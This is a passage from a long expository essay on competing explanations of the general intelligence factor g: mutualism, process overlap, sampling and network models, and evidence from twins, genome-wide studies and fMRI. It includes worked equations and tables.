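Another criticism is based on the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Kovacs and Conway cite gains of up to 15 points per generation on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar material, such as Raven's matrices, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. If one common property had risen, scores on all of these tests should have risen roughly in proportion to their *g* loadings. Some defenders of *g* accept this and conclude that the gains were not gains in *g*. That is consistent, but it means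 that scores on one of the most *g*-loaded tests can rise by a standard deviation while scores on other tests hardly change.

### Abilities that help each other grow

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) takes its explanation from ecology. Suppose biologists measure the water quality and the plants and animals of several lakes, and find that lakes that are better on one measure tend to be better on the rest. A general factor would summarise the lakes well, but the measures can correlate just because the species in a lake affect each other, without a hidden quantity that good lakes have more of. In the mutualism model, abilities take the place of species. For instance, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which let the child use that memory more efficiently.

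The mathematics comes from models of population growth. If $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}.$$

The first term describes how an ability develops without help from the others. It grows slowly at first, then faster, and levels off at a limit $K_i$, which stands for constraints such as the size of the brain system involved. The number $a_i$ sets the pace. The second term adds help from the other abilities, and the coupling $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability $j$ helps ability $i$. In the basic model, the limits, pace and starting levels vary independently across people, while the couplings are the same for everyone.

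Growth stops when the two terms cancel out. Dividing by $a_i x_i/K_i$ and rearranging gives

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a weighted sum of the other abilities' levels. Its growth rate and starting level don't affect this final level. For all abilities together, the solution is $x = (I-M)^{-1}K$, where $K$ is the vector of limits, $M$ is the matrix of couplings, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

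Take two abilities that help each other with a coupling of 0.3. Solving the pair of equations gives

$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + 0.3K_2}{0.91}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{K_2 + 0.3K_1}{0.91}.$$

Raising the first limit by 1 therefore raises the first ability by 1/0.91, or about 1.10, and the second by 0.3/0.91, or about 0.33. These increases are larger than 1 and 0.3 because the abilities feed back on each other. The first ability's initial rise of 1 lifts the second by 0.3, which lifts the first by another 0.09, and so on in ever smaller steps. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount across people, the finished abilities correlate at 0.55, even though they share no modules and no common property affects both.

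Van der Maas and colleagues simulated sixteen abilities in a thousand people. Without couplings between the abilities, the correlations were close to zero. With every coupling set to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the scores well. When they removed the couplings and instead correlated the abilities' limits at 0.5, as a common cause would, the results looked almost the same.

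The couplings don't have to be equal, or even all positive. When van der Maas and colleagues drew them at random so that about a fifth were negative, the positive manifold still appeared. They also produced a hierarchy like Carroll's by sorting the sixteen abilities into four groups, with couplings of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. The equilibrium formula then gives correlations of about 0.25 within a group and 0.13 between groups.

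#### What a local gain is worth

Under mutualism, a gain in one ability spreads to all the others, which seems at first to undermine the idea that modules must be improved one at a time. In the sixteen-ability simulation, raising one ability's limit by 1 would raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. The sum of the abilities would rise by 4, compared with 1 without the couplings.

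But the couplings magnify ordinary differences between people in the same way, so raising one limit by a standard deviation moves the sum by a quarter of its own standard deviation with or without them. The couplings do spread the gain across abilities. The ability whose limit was raised improves by 0.84 standard deviations and each of the others by 0.14, whereas without couplings it would improve by a full standard deviation and the others would not change. Mutualism would therefore help someone improve skills they could not train directly, but it would not help them move a person up the rankings.

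If abilities influence each other unequally, training some could improve the rest more than training others would, but the best ones to train can't be identified from their factor loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated one case in which a particular ability strongly influenced all the others and another in which all the others strongly influenced it. That ability had the highest loading in both cases. This can happen because correlation is symmetric even when influence runs only one way. If one ability helps a second but isn't helped by it, only an improvement in the first will also improve the other. Van der Maas and colleagues gave this as one reason to doubt that training working memory or speed would raise general intelligence.

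In the equation, the abilities' final levels depend on their limits and couplings, not on where they started. If practice pushes an ability above its equilibrium without changing any limit or coupling, the ability drifts back once the practice stops, and any gains it produced in other abilities fade too. Mutualism therefore doesn't predict that every successful training programme will have lasting benefits for other abilities.

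#### Objections to mutualism

With sixteen abilities, there are 240 possible couplings but only 120 correlations to explain, so a theorist who chose every coupling freely could fit almost any set of correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that researchers can restrict the couplings, for example by setting most of them to zero and using experiments to find out which abilities help each other. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (2024) cites evidence that gains in children's vocabulary improve their matrix reasoning, and vice versa, though the longitudinal evidence discussed later shows why such studies need careful interpretation. Until researchers measure the couplings separately, mutualism has the same weakness as a sampling model with freely chosen clusters, because both can be adjusted to fit almost any result.

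Van der Maas and colleagues argue that mutualism can explain why brain damage in adults sometimes impairs one ability and spares another, because the two may have helped each other in childhood without relying on each other now. Short-term memory, for example, matters while someone is learning a skill but less once the skill is automatic. In the growth equation, however, the help never ends. In the two-ability example with both limits at 3, each ability settles at 4.29, and destroying the first would make the second fall back to 3. To explain selective damage, the theory must also assume that the benefits of past help become permanent.

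The model also has difficulty explaining some genetic findings. Independent genetic influences on each limit can make *g* highly heritable, meaning that genetic differences are associated with much of the variation in it, without any gene having a large effect. But tests with higher *g*-loadings also tend to be more heritable, and van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this only by letting the genetic influences on different limits correlate at between 0.01 and 0.09. They describe these correlations as very weak, but the effects add up across many limits. With sixteen limits and a genetic correlation of 0.05, a shared genetic component would account for about 46% of the genetic variance in the total, which is close to bringing a common cause back into the model.

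Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best evidence against mutualism would be a variable that correlated perfectly with *g*, and that a strong general factor in infancy would also be a problem. As evidence for mutualism, they cite the finding that test scores in the first years of life barely predict adult scores, while scores in later childhood predict them well. But this pattern follows from the shape of the growth curve, and scores became more stable in the same way in their common-cause simulation, so it is weak evidence that abilities help each other.

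### A bottleneck that many tests share

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a version of Thomson's model in which the most widely shared processes are executive ones. These keep track of a goal, shut out distractions and suppress the first response that comes to mind. Verbal tests also share verbal processes and spatial tests share spatial ones, which explains why similar tests correlate more strongly. People vary in all of these processes, and no single process is used in every test.

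Kovacs and Conway base this on research into working memory. Memorising a list of words tests short-term memory. Remembering the last word of each sentence while reading a series of sentences requires at least as much storage, but it also requires people to divide their attention. The second kind of test predicts intelligence better, and its verbal and spatial versions correlate more with each other. This also answers part of Jensen's objection about repeating digits. Repeating them backwards demands more executive control than repeating them forwards, so the two tests overlap less than they appear to.

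The other difference from Thomson is that strengths can't always make up for weaknesses. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and failing any one of them means failing the problem. If someone has a 95% chance of passing each of nine steps but only a 30% chance of passing the other, and the steps succeed or fail independently, their chance of solving the problem is $0.95^9 \times 0.30$, or about 19%.

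| Improvement | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| One strong step raised from 0.95 to 1 | 20% |
| All nine strong steps raised to 1 | 30% |
| The weak step raised from 0.30 to 0.95 | 60% |

Bringing the worst of ten parts up to the standard of the others helps much more than perfecting the other nine. If many tests depend on the same weak part, repairing it would raise scores on all of them. So one part can be the best to improve even though performance depends on many. Which part that is depends on the person, and it changes once another part becomes the weakest.

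The published model is less strict than this example. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the probability of getting an item right is

$$P = \prod_{l=1}^{D}\frac{e^{s_l}}{1+e^{s_l}}, \qquad s_l=\sum_{m} a_l(\theta_{lm}-b_l).$$

Here $l$ runs over the $D$ kinds of process that the item needs, such as executive and spatial. The person's level on process $m$ of kind $l$ is $\theta_{lm}$, $b_l$ is the item's difficulty for that kind, and $a_l$ is how sharply success depends on ability. Levels add within a kind, so a strong spatial process can compensate for a weak one, but the probabilities of success for each kind multiply, so no amount of spatial ability can compensate for an executive failure. With $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and one process of each kind, someone at 0 on both has a 25% chance of success. Someone at −2 on the executive process and +2 on the spatial one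 has the same average level but only a 10% chance.

In this model, unlike Thomson's, tests should correlate more strongly among people of low ability. Moving the executive level from −2 to −1 raises the chance of passing the executive part from 12% to 27%, which more than doubles the chance of success on every item that needs it. Moving from 2 to 3 raises it only from 88% to 95%. Executive differences should therefore have a large effect on many tests among people at the low end and very little at the high end. Kovacs and Conway report this pattern of correlations, citing a 2017 meta-analysis. They also cite the finding that a person's worst performances on a task predict *g* better than their best ones, as one would expect if *g* mostly reflects lapses.

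Van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2006 that studies had not consistently replicated the first of these findings, and they warned that tests that are too easy for able people can distort the comparison. The 2017 work strengthens Kovacs and Conway's case, but factors other than a bottleneck could also weaken correlations among high scorers.

#### Whether the bottleneck is *g* under another name

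If nearly every test needs executive processes, and people who are good at one executive process are good at the others, process overlap theory becomes hard to distinguish from a theory in which *g* is a common cause. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) argues for this view. Kovacs and Conway say they are not equating *g* with a central executive. They quote a description of "an executive committee" of largely separate control processes, and they compare *g* to socioeconomic status, which summarises people's incomes and education without causing them.

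The comparison depends on the claim that the executive processes are separate, which is the weakest part of the theory. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, co-written by Kovacs and Conway, concedes that the two had treated the executive system as a black box. Researchers disagree about whether attention control is one ability or several, and standard attention tasks measure differences between people poorly. The pattern in the three data sets the paper reanalysed did not match the simulated one. The paper mostly attributes this to the methods of the earlier studies. That may be right, but the theory's central processes still lack a good independent measure.

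The dispute matters less than it seems for efforts to improve intelligence. Even if no executive process is *g*, improving a handful of them would be a far smaller task than improving Thomson's thousands of modules. But the theory implies that people whose executive processes already work well would gain little from improving them further.

### Growing networks and mixed models

The last explanation attributes the correlations to differences in what people know. *The Wiring of Intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and colleagues, 2019) models a mind as a network of facts and procedures that connect to each other as a person learns. People who have one piece are more likely to have the pieces connected to it, so tests that draw on connected pieces correlate. The model reproduces the positive manifold and a hierarchy of factors. It can also explain why children who start ahead often pull further ahead.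 Because each person has their own network, two people may reach the same score with different knowledge.

On this account, learning something well connected should make related things easier to learn, though the benefit would depend on what the person already knows. *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence*, a defence of the approach, calls the model "rudimentary at present". The model is less specific than mutualism about how much a given improvement would spread, so it is harder to test.

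More than one of these mechanisms may be at work. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues combined four of them in a single network: abilities help each other, tests sample several abilities at once, people's environments amplify their strengths, and some processes, such as working memory, are more central than others. The combined model explains more of the known findings than any one mechanism does, but it is also harder to refute, because when a result counts against one mechanism, another can usually explain it.

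Tests that each measured a single module could help separate the mechanisms. If existing tests correlate only because each uses many modules, these purer tests should not correlate. Under mutualism they still should, because the abilities themselves have become correlated. No one has a list of the mind's modules to build such tests from, so most of the evidence has to come from injuries, training and genes.

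| Model | If one part is damaged | If training improves one part | How genes should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Damage to the common property lowers every score; damage to a module lowers only the tests that use it | Better skills don't transfer, unless training reaches the common property, which lifts every test in line with its loading | Mostly through the common property, so the same variants affect all tests in line with their loadings |
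| Sampling | Scores fall on each test that uses the lost modules; highly correlated tests should rarely come apart | Transfer goes only to tests that use the trained modules, and the total barely moves | Many variants each affect some modules, and so some tests more than others |
| Mutualism | Early damage holds back other abilities; adult damage is selective only if past help has become permanent | A higher limit gives a large gain in one ability and small gains in those it helps; other gains fade | Separate variants affect separate limits, and their effects spread as children develop |
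| Process overlap | Executive damage lowers many scores; damage to verbal or spatial processes mostly affects one kind of test | Executive gains transfer widely for people held back by them, and little for others | Some variants affect executive processes and so many tests; others affect one kind of test |

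## Evidence from test scores, twins and DNA

The common-cause, sampling and mutualism models can all reproduce the same table of test correlations, so researchers need more than one table to choose between them. They have compared the general factors of different test batteries, fitted more detailed statistical models, tested the same people repeatedly, and traced the correlations back to genes. These studies all examine differences that already exist between people, and none of them changes one part of a mind to see what happens to the rest.

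### Agreement between test batteries

If *g* depended on which tests a psychologist picked, it would be a poor candidate for a property of people. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked whether it does, using the study of twins who grew up apart, mentioned earlier. The 436 participants took three test batteries, which different groups of psychologists had developed with different ideas of what mattered. They fitted a separate hierarchy to each battery, with its own *g* at the top, and estimated the correlations between the three *g* factors, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with one *g* in place of three fitted about as well.

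The sampling model predicts this too. In the earlier example of two ten-test batteries in which every test uses a random half of the modules, the summed scores correlated at 0.91. Those sums include what is specific to each test, but a correlation between factors excludes it. Any two tests in that example correlate at 0.5, whether they come from the same battery or different ones. The correlation between the factors is roughly the correlation across batteries divided by the correlation within them, which is 0.5/0.5, or 1.

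The result does rule out a mind in which each battery has its own pool of modules. In the earlier example with clustered overlap, tests correlated at 0.50 if they shared a home pool and at 0.30 if they did not. With those correlations, the *g* factors of two batteries with different home pools would correlate at only 0.6.

A test's loading on *g* also stays much the same when the test is moved to another battery. Johnson and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Thorndike, who inserted 17 tests into six batteries in turn and compared their loadings. The median correlation between the loadings from two batteries was 0.83. This is also unsurprising under the sampling model, because a test's loading depends on the fraction of all modules it uses, not on the other tests in the battery.

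*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries that had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The *g* factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest value was 0.77. That test consists of four very similar kinds of pattern puzzle. Sampling theory and common-cause theory can both reasonably explain the lower correlations. Under sampling theory, four similar puzzles draw on a narrow selection of modules. Under common-cause theory, their shared factor mixes *g* with a knack for pattern puzzles. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (2013) also found strong correlations between general factors, in five samples of 83 to 200 young people.

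This is good evidence that one number gives a stable summary of people's scores. Johnson and colleagues caution that their result doesn't clarify the factor's biological basis.

### Factors against networks

A network model joins tests directly to each other with lines, without any factors. Each line represents a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two tests among people with the same scores on all the other tests. If abilities help each other grow, as mutualism holds, a network seems a natural way to describe them.

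In *Extending psychometric network analysis*, Kan, van der Maas and Levine (2019) compared the two kinds of model on the scores of 1,800 people who took all 15 subtests of the Wechsler adult scale. The factor model had four broad abilities with *g* above them. For the network, they removed the lines whose strength was probably zero. On a standard measure of misfit, where 0 is perfect, the *g* model scored 923 and the network 130. The network had 30 more adjustable numbers, but it also did better on criteria that penalise a model for extra ones. Kan and colleagues concluded that mutualism was the preferred explanation.

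Their own figures suggest a narrower conclusion. They also fitted a model with the same four broad abilities but no *g*, in which the abilities could correlate in any way. Its misfit was 897, so adding *g* accounts for 26 points of a gap of nearly 800. Most of the gap comes from requiring each subtest to belong to only one broad ability, which a believer in *g* need not assume. Mental arithmetic, for example, might well depend on verbal comprehension as well as working memory.

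Two other data sets in the same paper have similar limits. In a sample of 301 schoolchildren, a network found in a random half of the children also fit the other half better than the *g* model did. But the *g* model had only three broad abilities, and adding *g* to three abilities does not change the fit, so the poor fit again came from the part of the model below *g*. In a telephone survey of nearly 3,800 American adults, a network found in people aged 35 to 54 also fit the data from older people, although the strengths of its connections changed. The rival model in that survey had two correlated factors and no *g*. These checks show that the networks are more than quirks of one sample, but they hardly test *g*.

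A network may win just because it is flexible. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* discusses this problem for factor models, where a more flexible model tends to fit better when none of the candidates is true. Factor models are special cases of network models, so the same worry applies here. Kan and colleagues tried to address it by simulation. When they generated data from the *g* model, that model came out best on their criteria in 87% or more of the runs and the network never did, so flexibility alone doesn't guarantee a win. But when they generated data straight from the observed correlations, with neither model true, the network won every time on one of the stricter criteria. A network can therefore win because it is close to the data, even if it didn't produce them.

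A line in a network also does not mean that one ability influences another. Tests A to D from the sampling model correlate only because they share independent modules, and none of the abilities affects another. Among people with equal scores on C and D, the correlation between A and B falls from 0.56 to 0.40, and among people with equal scores on A and B, the correlation between C and D falls from 0.30 to 0.10. Because these correlations do not fall to zero, an analyst with enough data would draw a line between every pair. Mutual influences can also be mistaken for a general factor. Kan and colleagues worked out a set of mutual influences among Spearman's six school measures, from 0.28 between Classics and French to 0.07 between pitch and music, that exactly reproduces the correlations of a one-factor model.

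The argument over these comparisons has since become fairly technical. McFarland, who ran the simulations of abilities that help and hurt, used standard statistical software to compare the models. Kan, De Jonge and colleagues replied in *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* that such software isn't suitable for this. *Comparing factor and network models of cognitive abilities using twin data* (2024) extends the comparison to twins. Twin data let researchers split each correlation into a genetic and an environmental part, but a factor or a network can describe either of the two resulting tables.

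### Following the same people over time

Mutualism is a theory of how abilities grow, so testing people repeatedly should be a better way to evaluate it than using a single set of scores. Kan and colleagues cite two such studies in its favour, by Kievit and colleagues (2017) and Hofman and colleagues (2018). Kievit's group found that people with higher vocabulary scores gained more in matrix reasoning, and that people with higher reasoning scores gained more in vocabulary. They argued that other accounts do not predict this.

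In its simplest form, the analysis estimates an equation like

$$R_2 - R_1 = a + bR_1 + cV_1 + \text{error},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are a person's reasoning scores on two occasions and $V_1$ is their vocabulary on the first. The number of interest is $c$, the coupling. If it is positive, then of two people who started with the same reasoning score, the one with the larger vocabulary tends to gain more.

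A common cause can also make $c$ positive. Suppose some children have more of a property that makes them learn everything faster. Of two children with equal reasoning scores, the one with the larger vocabulary probably has more of this property and will therefore gain more in reasoning. Vocabulary would then predict gains in reasoning without causing them.

Measurement error can have the same effect even if nobody changes. Suppose people's true reasoning ability stays fixed and correlates at 0.6 with their vocabulary scores, and 20% of the variance in the reasoning test is noise. Someone with a large vocabulary and a mediocre reasoning score was probably a bit unlucky and will tend to do better next time. Among people with the same first reasoning score, each extra standard deviation of vocabulary predicts an apparent gain of 0.15 standard deviations on the reasoning test. Researchers can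 reduce this problem by measuring each ability with several tests, but more tests won't remove the effect of the fast learners.

So the claim that only mutualism predicts such couplings is too strong. The evidence is also mixed. Ferrer and McArdle (2004) examined whether fluid reasoning helps knowledge grow, as the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in his investment theory. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) quote the study's conclusion in *More than "just 1 g"?*: "the answer seems to be negative". This doesn't refute mutualism, which doesn't require every ability to help every other, but reasoning and knowledge are about the most obvious pair for it to apply to.

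### A proposal for two general factors

Sarraf and colleagues reanalysed 66 subtests from six children's batteries, taken by 3,927 people aged 6 to 18. They are mainly interested in an odd reversal between broad abilities and individual tests. Among the broad abilities, fluid reasoning was almost identical to *g*, with a loading of 0.99, while knowledge (which psychologists call crystallised ability) loaded at 0.81. But individual knowledge tests had a higher average loading on *g* (0.71) than individual reasoning tests (0.66). Johnson and colleagues had found something similar, with loadings of 0.81 or 0.82 for three vocabulary tests and 0.67 for Raven's matrices.

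This is less of a paradox than it seems, because knowledge tests are more like each other than reasoning tests are. In a hierarchy, a test's loading on *g* is its loading on the broad ability multiplied by the broad ability's loading on *g*. The averages therefore imply that a typical reasoning test loads on its broad ability at about 0.67 ($0.99 \times 0.67 = 0.66$) and a typical knowledge test at about 0.88 ($0.81 \times 0.88 = 0.71$).

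Sarraf and colleagues propose a more ambitious explanation with two general factors. One is a real cause, tied to fluid reasoning and executive control. The other is a summary of many influences that act on tests separately, and it shows up mainly in knowledge. If they are right, both sides of the old dispute are partly correct.

The evidence for this is weak. In the reported network, knowledge tests have 97% of the possible links with each other, while reasoning tests have 55%. But two tests count as linked whenever their correlation passes a threshold, so the difference mostly shows that knowledge tests correlate more with each other. In four studies with genetic data, genetic influences that reach tests without passing through the main general factor were stronger for knowledge tests by 0.04 on average, with differences ranging from −0.004 to 0.122 across the studies.

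In one of these studies, 14 of the 20 tests (70%) showed such an influence in the positive direction, and Sarraf and colleagues give the probability of this by chance as 0.037. That is the probability of exactly 14 heads in 20 coin tosses. The relevant figure is the probability of 14 or more, which is 0.058.

More usefully, they suggest that no single reasoning test can engage everything that fluid reasoning involves, while a vocabulary test measures fairly directly how much a person has learned and retained. In the sampling model, a vocabulary score depends on all the modules that helped the person learn words over many years. These could be a large share of the total, even if recalling a word uses only a few. This would partly answer Jensen's objection about vocabulary and Raven's matrices, but it is a guess because nobody has counted the modules.

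### Twins and shared genetic influences

Identical twins share essentially all of their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If one twin's vocabulary predicts the other's spatial ability better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, that suggests some of the same genetic differences affect both abilities. Researchers measure this overlap with a genetic correlation, the correlation between the genetic parts of two scores.

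Diverse mental abilities correlate at about 0.30 on average, according to Trzaskowski and colleagues (2013), but their genetic correlations are consistently above 0.50 in more than a dozen twin studies. To see how much this contributes, write the correlation between two tests as

$$r = h_1h_2\,r_G + e_1e_2\,r_E.$$

Here $h_1^2$ and $h_2^2$ are the shares of variance in each test associated with genetic differences, $e_1^2$ and $e_2^2$ are the remaining shares, and $r_G$ and $r_E$ are the genetic and environmental correlations. If genetic differences account for half the variance in each test and the genetic correlation is 0.6, they contribute $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$ to the correlation between the tests, which alone would match the average correlation between abilities.

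Tests that share modules will also share genetic influences, because a genetic variant that improves one module will raise scores on every test that uses it. The same pattern would appear if most of the genes involved affected the mind in general, which is the more obvious explanation. In the module account, if all modules are equally heritable, the genetic correlation between two tests is the same fraction of shared modules as before, $n_{ij}/\sqrt{n_in_j}$.

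Two abilities can be genetically correlated even if no gene directly influences both. In the earlier mutualism example, two abilities with unrelated limits and a coupling of 0.3 ended up correlating at 0.55. If one set of genes influences the first limit and a separate set influences the second, the genetic correlation between the developed abilities is also 0.55, because genes that raise one ability indirectly raise the other. Trzaskowski and colleagues mention some evidence that genetic correlations rise during childhood, which is consistent with mutualism but also with a common cause that becomes more important with age.

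### The general factor in DNA

De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, looked for the pattern directly in DNA. They used seven short tests from UK Biobank, the British health study described earlier, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. For each test, they estimated how strongly each of millions of common genetic variants was associated with higher or lower scores. They then compared these estimates across the whole genome to see how far the same variants were associated with scores on different tests.

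The genetic correlations were all positive and averaged 0.53, while the ordinary correlations between the scores averaged 0.23. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance, while the usual *g* accounted for 26.5% of the ordinary variance. Part of the difference is due to noise in the short tests, which lowers ordinary correlations but not genetic ones. In a smaller Scottish study of four quite different tests, the average genetic correlation was similar, at 0.52.

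The share varied enormously between tests:

| Test | Share of its genetic variance due to genetic *g* |
|---|---|
| Tapping numbers and letters alternately | 95% |
| Planning moves of rings between pegs | 73% |
| Matching symbols to digits | 69% |
| Completing visual patterns | 68% |
| Verbal and number puzzles | 51% |
| Remembering the places of matching cards | 42% |
| Reaction time | 9% |

These are shares of the genetic variance only, so the 95% doesn't mean that genes almost determine how well someone does on the first test. The result for reaction time fits poorly with theories that explain *g* by mental speed. Eysenck's reaction-time task had an average loading of 0.58, but here the genetic loading is only 0.31. The UK Biobank score is noisy because it averaged only four button presses, but noise has little effect on genetic correlations, so it explains little of the low loading.

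One genetic factor fitted these seven tests well, but it was not enough when more tests were included. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* fitted one factor to twelve UK Biobank tests, and the model scored 0.71 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want more than 0.9. A model with three correlated factors scored 0.96, and the two most closely related factors correlated at 0.65. Spearman's original theory similarly proved insufficient once psychologists had larger sets of tests. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* also treats a hierarchy with verbal and nonverbal groups as the best-fitting genetic model. A meta-analysis reported by the news site PsyPost found narrower abilities to be as heritable as *g*. Much of the genetic influence on mental abilities is therefore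 not general.

### What individual variants do

A table of genetic correlations has the same weakness as any other table of correlations, but DNA also lets researchers examine one place in the genome at a time. If a variant acts through a single common property, its effect on each test should be proportional to that test's loading. De la Fuente and colleagues found 30 places in the genome associated with genetic *g*, 18 of which had already turned up in studies of cognition or education that did not use UK Biobank. Three of the 30 failed a test of this proportionality. Another 21 places had effects that were clearly out of proportion but were not associated with *g* overall.

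One of the three variants that failed, on chromosome 3, had its largest effects on puzzles, patterns, planning and the alternating task, and negligible effects on speed and memory. It seems to affect modules that only some of the tests use. Another variant with out-of-proportion effects, in the gene *APOE*, is a known risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. Its effects followed the loadings closely except on the verbal and number puzzles, where it had almost none. In UK Biobank, scores on those puzzles differ little with age, so de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the variant affects how people's minds age.

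The 27 places that passed might seem to favour a common cause, and they do count against a very simple version of sampling in which each variant affects one module. But a variant can affect more than one. Suppose it improves $K$ modules, scattered at random among all $N$, by a small amount $\delta$ each. A test that uses a fraction $p_i$ of the modules gains $Kp_i\delta$. The standard deviation of its scores is $\sigma\sqrt{Np_i}$, so the gain in standard units is

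$$\frac{Kp_i\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{Np_i}} = \frac{K\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{N}}\,\sqrt{p_i}.$$

In the sampling model, the loading of test $i$ is $\sqrt{p_i}$. A genetic variant that affects many scattered modules therefore passes the statistical check for proportional effects as well as one that acts through a single property.

A variant with such wide effects is an input shared by many modules, and because people differ in it, their modules don't vary fully independently. As the earlier calculation showed, with a thousand modules even a tiny departure from independence can account for much of *g*. Thomson would then be right that there are many modules, but wrong that they vary independently. The size of this effect is unclear, because twenty-seven places in the genome are few compared with the number that probably contribute. A variant can also pass the statistical test because the data are too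 weak to reveal uneven effects, and two of the seven cognitive tests had only about 11,000 participants.

### Thousands of small effects

Nobody has found a gene for *g*, and it is now very unlikely that one exists. Thousands of genetic variants seem to contribute, each very slightly. If 10,000 variants accounted equally for half of the variance in IQ, and each came in two equally common forms, swapping one of a person's two copies of a variant for the form linked to higher IQ would raise IQ by 0.15 points. Swapping 100 copies would raise it by 15 points. This assumes that the effects add up and that each variant causes the difference itself, rather than lying near the variant that does.

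There is no one genetic place to improve. The arithmetic is the same as with a thousand modules, and it supports Hanson's conclusion for existing genetic variants. But the number of genes doesn't rule out a single place to improve in the brain, because thousands of variants might affect one property of it. In the comments on dynomight's LessWrong essay *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021), a reader called tailcalled compares this to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all heat an object, but once it is hot, it makes no difference which of them heated it. dynomight offers the efficiency of certain channels in nerve cells as an imaginary example of such a property. Both find a single bottleneck of this kind implausible.

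The small effects of natural genetic variants are also a poor guide to how much an intervention could do. Statins lower cholesterol a great deal by blocking an enzyme, yet common variants near the gene for that enzyme change cholesterol only slightly. These studies would also miss a gene that hardly varies between people, however important its product was to thinking.

It is also uncertain how much of the genetic influence begins with differences in how the brain works. Kan, whose work Sarraf and colleagues discuss, has suggested that knowledge tests load heavily on the general factor and are highly heritable partly because genes and environments are correlated. Children who find learning a little easier may read more, choose harder courses and get more encouragement. A genetic variant could then raise scores on many tests through schooling, and its effect might shrink or disappear in children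 who all had the same schooling.

De la Fuente and colleagues, who studied only people of European ancestry in Britain, say their findings are not enough to determine what causes the positive manifold. They list overlapping influences and mutual reinforcement as open possibilities. Researchers have begun to look for biological pathways that the variants have in common, but *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* describes the mechanisms shared across mental abilities as relatively elusive.

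## Evidence from brain imaging and brain damage

Jensen called the sampling model circular because its defenders used the correlations between tests to infer which tests share modules, then used the shared modules to explain those correlations. Brain scans offer a way to measure sharing without relying on the correlations. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain called voxels. Blood oxygen rises where nerve cells work harder. If two tests share many modules, they should activate many of the same voxels, and their scores should correlate strongly.

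### Whether shared activity predicts correlated scores

Rabaglia, Marcus and Lane (2011) made this comparison using a meta-analysis of published scans, which listed the brain areas most often active in each kind of task. They looked at how far the areas for different tasks overlapped. Where the meta-analysis listed several areas as equally common, they picked the one that allowed the most overlap, but picking at random didn't change the results. They also simulated test scores and fitted a general factor to them. The factor was equally strong whether they added a lot of random error to the scores or a little.

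They concluded that the positive manifold comes largely from tasks overlapping in the brain, and that correlated abilities are therefore compatible with a modular mind. Their modules were much larger than Thomson's bonds, on the scale of brain regions or populations of nerve cells. But a simulation can only show that overlap would be enough to produce the correlations. The map was also coarse because it used Brodmann areas, which divide the brain's surface by how its cells look under a microscope. In *RE*, a reply to critics of their own work, Hampshire and Owen (2014) point out that these areas match the brain's functional divisions badly. Two tasks can activate the same Brodmann area without sharing any smaller part of it.

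Soreq, Violante and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences*, measured voxel by voxel how much brain activity overlaps between tasks. They scanned 60 healthy young adults doing twelve short tasks from an online intelligence test. For each pair of tasks they calculated a Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of voxels active in both tasks divided by the sum of the numbers active in each. The coefficient is 1 if the tasks activate the same voxels and 0 if they share none. Data on how similar the scores were for each pair of tasks came from earlier studies of more than 60,000 people who had done the tasks online. Across the 66 pairs, overlap in the brain correlated with similarity in scores at 0.63.

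This is good support for the idea that tests correlate when they use the same parts of the brain, though it is weaker than the published p-value suggests, because the 66 pairs come from only twelve tasks and so are not independent observations. The result also concerns only which pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others, so a common cause that raised every correlation by the same amount might not show up in it.

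The size of the overlaps is harder to reconcile with the sampling model. The average Dice coefficient was 0.8, and no pair fell below 0.7. If each voxel were one of Thomson's modules and two tests used equal numbers of them, the Dice coefficient would equal the correlation that his formula predicts, so these tests should correlate at about 0.8. The actual correlations are much lower. The loadings that Hampshire and Owen report for the same battery imply that three factors together account for 45% of the variance in scores. The leading component of twelve tests with an average correlation of $r$ accounts for at least $(1+11r)/12$ of the variance, so the average correlation can't be above 0.4.

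Noise in short online tests explains some of this gap. A voxel also contains many thousands of nerve cells, and two tests may use different cells within it. Some of the activity probably comes from seeing the screen and pressing buttons, which healthy adults all do well enough. Rasero (2024) also cautions that the same pattern of activity can emerge from many different networks. Shared activity is therefore a rough guide to which tests share more modules, and it overstates how many they share.

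### Two networks or one general factor

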